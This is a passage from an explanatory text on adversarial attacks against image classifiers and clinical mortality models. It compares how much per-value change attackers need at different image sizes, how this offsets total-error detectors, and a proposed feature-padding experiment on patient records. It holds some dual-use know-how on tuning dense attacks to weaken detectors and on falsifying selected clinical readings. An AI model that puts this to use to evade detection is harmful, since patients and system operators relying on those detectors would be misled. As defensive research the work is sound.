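In practice, dense attacks on images did become easier as the images got larger. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same pictures to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels per side, and trained 192 networks on three datasets. They measured the mean squared change per value needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this figure for the most robust network at each size. The last column uses the earlier formula to estimate how the evidence available to a total-error detector changes, assuming independent errors of the same size at both resolutions.

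| Dataset | Change needed, 64 pixels per side | Change needed, 400 pixels per side | Reduction | Evidence at 400 pixels relative to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | 5.6 times | 1.1 times |
| Vegetable seeds | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 15 times | 0.4 times |
| AI-generated pictures | 0.0000711 | 0.00000308 | 23 times | 0.3 times |

The larger pictures have 39 times as many values, so a dense change of fixed size per value would produce about six times as much evidence. But the attacker can succeed on larger pictures with a smaller change per value. This almost cancels the detector's advantage for food pictures and more than cancels it for the other two datasets. More values therefore make dense attacks much easier to detect only if the attacker keeps the change per value the same.

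This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dimension, because shrinking a picture also removes detail, and the networks for small pictures were usually less accurate. One of the four network types also resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it, so for that type only the number of values the attacker could change varied. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the networks.

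Attacks can be detected even when inputs are large. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports unusually high detection rates for white-box attacks on radiological images. The method disturbs each image and checks how the prediction changes, without training a detector. The paper also claims that attackers cannot craft an adaptive attack against the method, but this claim needs independent testing.

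### Varying the number of features alone

A direct test would keep the patients, the mortality model and the attack the same, and change only the number of values the detector receives. Researchers could add columns of real measurements, shuffled between patients, to the 912-value grid. Each new column would look like clinical data but contain no information about the patient. Only the detector would receive these columns, and the attacker would still change the same 27 entries.

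If the independence assumption held, the evidence in the total error would fall from 0.63 spreads to 0.45 with twice as many values and to 0.20 with ten times as many. A detector based on the largest error should lose much less. Repeating the test with different numbers of training patients would show how much of any decline comes from having too little data per feature. Repeating it with a dense attack would test the prediction that extra values help detection when the attacker changes all of them by a fixed amount.

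No one appears to have tested on patient records how the number of features alone affects detection. The pixel-copying experiment by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues comes closest, but it used images and measured how easily an attack succeeds, not how easily a detector finds it. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) keeps the input size fixed and limits the number of dimensions in which the attacker can change the input. That design would also suit hospital records, where a person who can falsify the glucose readings may have no access to the other 18 variables.
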